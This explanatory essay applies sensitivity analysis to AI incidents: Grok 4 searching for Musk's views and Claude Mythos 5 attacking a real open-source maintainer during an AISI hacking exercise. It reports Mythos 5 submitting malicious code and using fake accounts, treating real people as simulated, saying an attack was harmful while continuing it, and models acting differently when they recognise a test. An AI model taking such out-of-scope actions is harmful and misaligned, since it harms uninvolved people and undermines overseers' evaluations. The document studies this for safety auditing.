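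Willison tried a related change, replacing "who do you" with "who should one" in the question. The model then ran several broader searches and produced a table of arguments for both sides. This fits the idea that questions about the model's own opinion trigger the search for Musk's views, but it was a single run. Another user who asked the original question saw the model search for Grok's earlier statements and answer "Palestine". The model's visible reasoning in Willison's run only partly supports xAI's account, because it gave Musk's influence as the reason for looking up his views and didn't mention agreeing with the company.

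A third fault would be easier to trace to its cause. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison reports that xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. An auditor could leave out that instruction, remove the meme from the search results and ask again. If the model stopped using the name, its answer had depended on the search results.

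Deleting text can also fix a problem without identifying its cause. Removing all eleven lines would have worked even if xAI had blamed the wrong three, as long as the lines responsible were among the eleven. But a developer who trusted that mistaken diagnosis could later bring the problem back by restoring one of the other eight.

xAI treated the change to Grok 4's prompt as a stopgap. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a developer's comment in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Business customers can use a version of Grok without the prompts that xAI writes for X, so if the model itself tends to look for Musk's opinion, a line in those prompts doesn't help them.

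## The Mythos 5 incident: editing the context to see what changes

xAI named the lines behind Grok's posts but didn't publish its measurements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave far more detail when it investigated an incident in its own tests. In July 2026 it set Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and the model acted against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer, who runs the project, to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

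During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI was not yet sure how far the model believed this. If the attack depended on that belief, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. AISI tested this by editing the model's context.

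### Editing the model's notes

When an agent's transcript becomes too long for the model, the software replaces it with a *compaction summary*, and the model continues from there. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that this attack ran over nine such cycles. A summary is convenient to edit because adding a fact to it imitates a case in which the model learned that fact earlier, and the experimenter doesn't have to rewrite the whole transcript to match.

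*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers summarized the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code to the project. They edited the summary and ran two tests on each version. In the first, the model resumed the task for up to 50 turns while a simulator invented the results of its tool calls, so nothing reached the internet. In the second, the researchers asked the model directly whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise and whether it would harm a real person.

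Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 16 edits. Some stated facts directly, for example that the accounts fell outside the authorized targets, or that the consequences would affect real people. Others removed or corrected details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. The researchers tested random selections of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to all 16 edits, with 25 runs for each number, or 225 runs per model.

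Mythos 5's own notes contained misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", which the experimenters replaced with neutral ones in every version. Even the version with none of the 16 edits therefore differed slightly from the original summary. The replacements made the test of the 16 edits fairer, but the experiment can't show how much the misleading words contributed to the attack. Running the original summary as well would have measured that.

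### What the model said and what it did

With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But its rate of attack didn't change as the number of edits rose, and with all 16 it attacked in every observed run. The edits controlled what the model said about the attack but not whether it attacked, so an auditor who measured only its answers would have concluded that four short corrections fixed the problem.

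Some of the edits supplied the answers, so it is unsurprising that the answers changed. A model whose notes describe the accounts as out of scope only has to repeat this when asked. The question also changes the prompt by drawing attention to harm. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The answers and the attacks came from separate runs, so the gap between them doesn't show that the model had the harm in mind while it attacked. It may often not have considered harm until it was asked.

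Mythos 5's stated reasons were a poor guide to what the attack depended on. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They take this one-sidedness as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favors conclusions that let it continue with the task. They say they would need information about the model's training to confirm the origin of this reasoning.

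Several edits removed details that appeared in these arguments, such as the project's low download counts. The attack continued, so it probably didn't depend on those details being in the notes. The model could still have seen some of them, because the simulator based its replies on the original transcripts.

The edits left most of the summary's plan in place. Even after all 16 edits, the next steps still included continuing the attack, which contradicted the statement that the accounts were out of scope. The experiment therefore tested whether changing the facts would stop the model from following a plan already in its notes. Deleting the plan and leaving the facts unchanged would test whether the model would continue the attack without it.

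Järviniemi and colleagues also tried a stronger change. To the summary with all 16 edits, they added a section headed as a scope correction, which forbade any attack on the maintainers and told the model to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%). The prohibition prevented most of the attacks, but it was not reliable. The section mostly repeated facts already in the edited notes, so the explicit order probably made the difference. Nobody tested the order without the 16 edits, though, and it may have worked only in combination with them.

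The order's position may also have weakened it. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that operators normally put such limits in the system prompt or the user's message, but here the order appeared in what looked like the model's own notes. Moving the same words to the system prompt would test this.

### Sixteen edits and one average

Like a global method, this experiment varied 16 parts of the prompt together, at random, instead of one at a time. But it was still local in that every version came from the same transcript. The random masks on pictures had the same limitation.

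It also falls short of a global method because Järviniemi and colleagues reported only averages by number of edits, not the effect of each edit. Very different explanations fit the finding that about four edits changed the model's answers. Each edit might contribute a little, or any one of three edits might be enough while the other 13 do nothing. In the second case, a random selection of two edits would include at least one of the three 35% of the time, and a selection of four would do so 61% of the time, so the answers would still change at around four edits.

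The existing runs could help distinguish these explanations, since each edit should appear in about half of the runs. But the edits are correlated, because a run with 14 edits contains nearly all the possible edits and a run with two contains almost none. If every selection of a given size is equally likely, the correlation between any two edits is about 0.38, so the standard estimators for Sobol indices don't apply.

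The kind of balanced design that would suit Grok's eleven lines can test 16 edits in 32 combinations. Running each combination seven times would take 224 runs, one fewer than AISI used per model, and would give a separate estimate of each edit's effect. Some combinations might contain edits that contradict each other. Järviniemi and colleagues avoided this by checking that the edits in each selection were compatible.

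### When the output never varies

Even a balanced design couldn't show which parts of the prompt led to Mythos 5's attacks if the model attacked every time. The output would have no variance, as in the three-part example with the rule always present, so the indices would be undefined (0/0). Reporting an index as 0 would wrongly suggest that the output varied and that some other part of the prompt explained the variation.

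The rate is more informative. An attack in 25 of 25 runs gives a 95% interval from about 87% to 100%, so the edits may have had an effect too small for this sample to reveal. If they had lowered the true rate to 90%, 25 attacks in a row would still have had a 7% chance of occurring.

Widening the range of prompts can also make the index usable. Suppose an auditor pools the 25 runs with all 16 edits and the 25 that also had the prohibition. The attack rates are 100% and 12%, the overall rate is 56%, and the prohibition explains

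0.44² / (0.56 × 0.44) = 79%

of the variance. The numerator is the square of each group's distance from the overall rate. As with the political personas, this share depends on which versions the auditor includes.

A finer measure of the output may also help. Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the runs into five categories, then reduced these to attack or no attack, counting preparations as an attack. The edits might have moved runs between categories, for instance from a completed attack to a prepared one, without changing the final figure.

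### Ten other models and a hundred other scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave the edited summaries to other models. Across ten models, including Mythos 5, the models continued the attack in 42% of the 2,250 runs. The main comparison covers seven of these models. Six of them frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

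The gap between the models' words and actions depended on the question. When the experimenters asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5, one of the models tested, also classified the responses.

These runs all started from the same attack, already in progress. To test whether the behavior was more general, AISI also created 100 hacking exercises, each starting with a summary of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

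| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason stated in runs that stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
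| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same rate, but probably for different reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. It did attack frequently in the replays of the incident, where the summary already included a working account and a plan. Part of that difference comes from the table's stricter measure, which leaves out preparations. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because the model ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

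### Awareness of being tested

The main comparison of replays leaves out GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, because it too often recognized that the environment was fake. In 89% of its runs across the 100 scenarios, it stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the rest. A model may attack more freely if it thinks no real people are involved, so the 32% in the table could be too high.

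Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish this *simulation awareness* from *evaluation awareness*, which in their study means recognizing that the exercise is a test of the model's own conduct. Evaluation awareness is likely to make a model behave better, so a low attack rate could understate how often the model would attack outside a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

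Either kind of awareness acts as an input missing from the auditor's list of prompt parts, and it can change the overall attack rate a lot. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 5% when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, the overall rate is 59%. If a later version suspects a test in 90% of runs, the overall rate falls to about 10%, even though the rate in each situation is unchanged.

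Comparing runs with and without voiced suspicion is only a partial remedy, because the suspicion wasn't assigned at random. An implausible scenario could both make the model suspicious and make an attack look pointless. A better test would vary the clues, such as how realistic the tool results are, and measure both suspicion and attacks. Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it in their reasoning.

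Developers already measure how common such awareness is. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema cites Anthropic's figures from a procedure that examines a model's internal states. The procedure linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. An auditor needs that estimate to correct an attack rate.

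### Anthropic's replays from earlier and later points

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day as AISI, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It found that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model, and it concentrated on the same attack. Anthropic also replayed the transcript without internet access, but it started from several points and edited the transcript, including the model's earlier reasoning, where AISI had edited a summary. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the results, shown here as the share of replays in which the model began or continued the attack:

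| Start of the replay | Without edits | With edits about real people |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 83% | 13% |
| During the attack | 98% | 95% |

The edits lowered the rate by 70 percentage points before the attack, but by only 3 once it was under way. Anthropic suggests that the attack had gained a kind of "momentum". In sensitivity analysis, this is an interaction between the edited text and the stage of the task. Testing at only one stage would have missed it.

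AISI's main result fits the second row. Its summary came from a point after the model had begun to act against the maintainer, and facts about real people had no visible effect on the attack there. Another AISI experiment is also consistent with momentum. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of 25 replays and found that it called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. It did so even though another model judged that the tool results pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the replays and supported a link in only one.

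Anthropic's table has possible explanations other than momentum. The edits before the attack changed the model's own reasoning to note a risk to real people, while those during the attack made it clearer that the developers were real, so the two columns compare different changes. A late transcript also contains much more text in favor of the attack, which may outweigh a few added sentences. An experimenter could test this by inserting the same sentence at both stages and keeping the amount of earlier text equal. With AISI's prohibition, 22 of 25 runs didn't continue the attack, which suggests that an attack in progress can be stopped, but the prohibition was an order and Anthropic's edits supplied information.

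The two organizations differ most over the newer models. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack in 0% to 13% of cases. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized a test. Neither set of replays settles this. Anthropic lists as limitations that its newer models were continuing a transcript Mythos 5 had written and that a Claude model simulated the tool results.

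AISI's edits also left the operator's text unchanged. The system prompt told the model not to give up if its first approach failed and to try different methods. According to Bot Mutiny, the task instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended route, and AISI accepted in August that its design choices had enabled the behavior to some degree. Replays from before the attack could remove the line about persistence in one version and correct the mistake in another, to test each separately. About 35 replays of each version would be enough to detect a fall in the attack rate from 83% to 53%.
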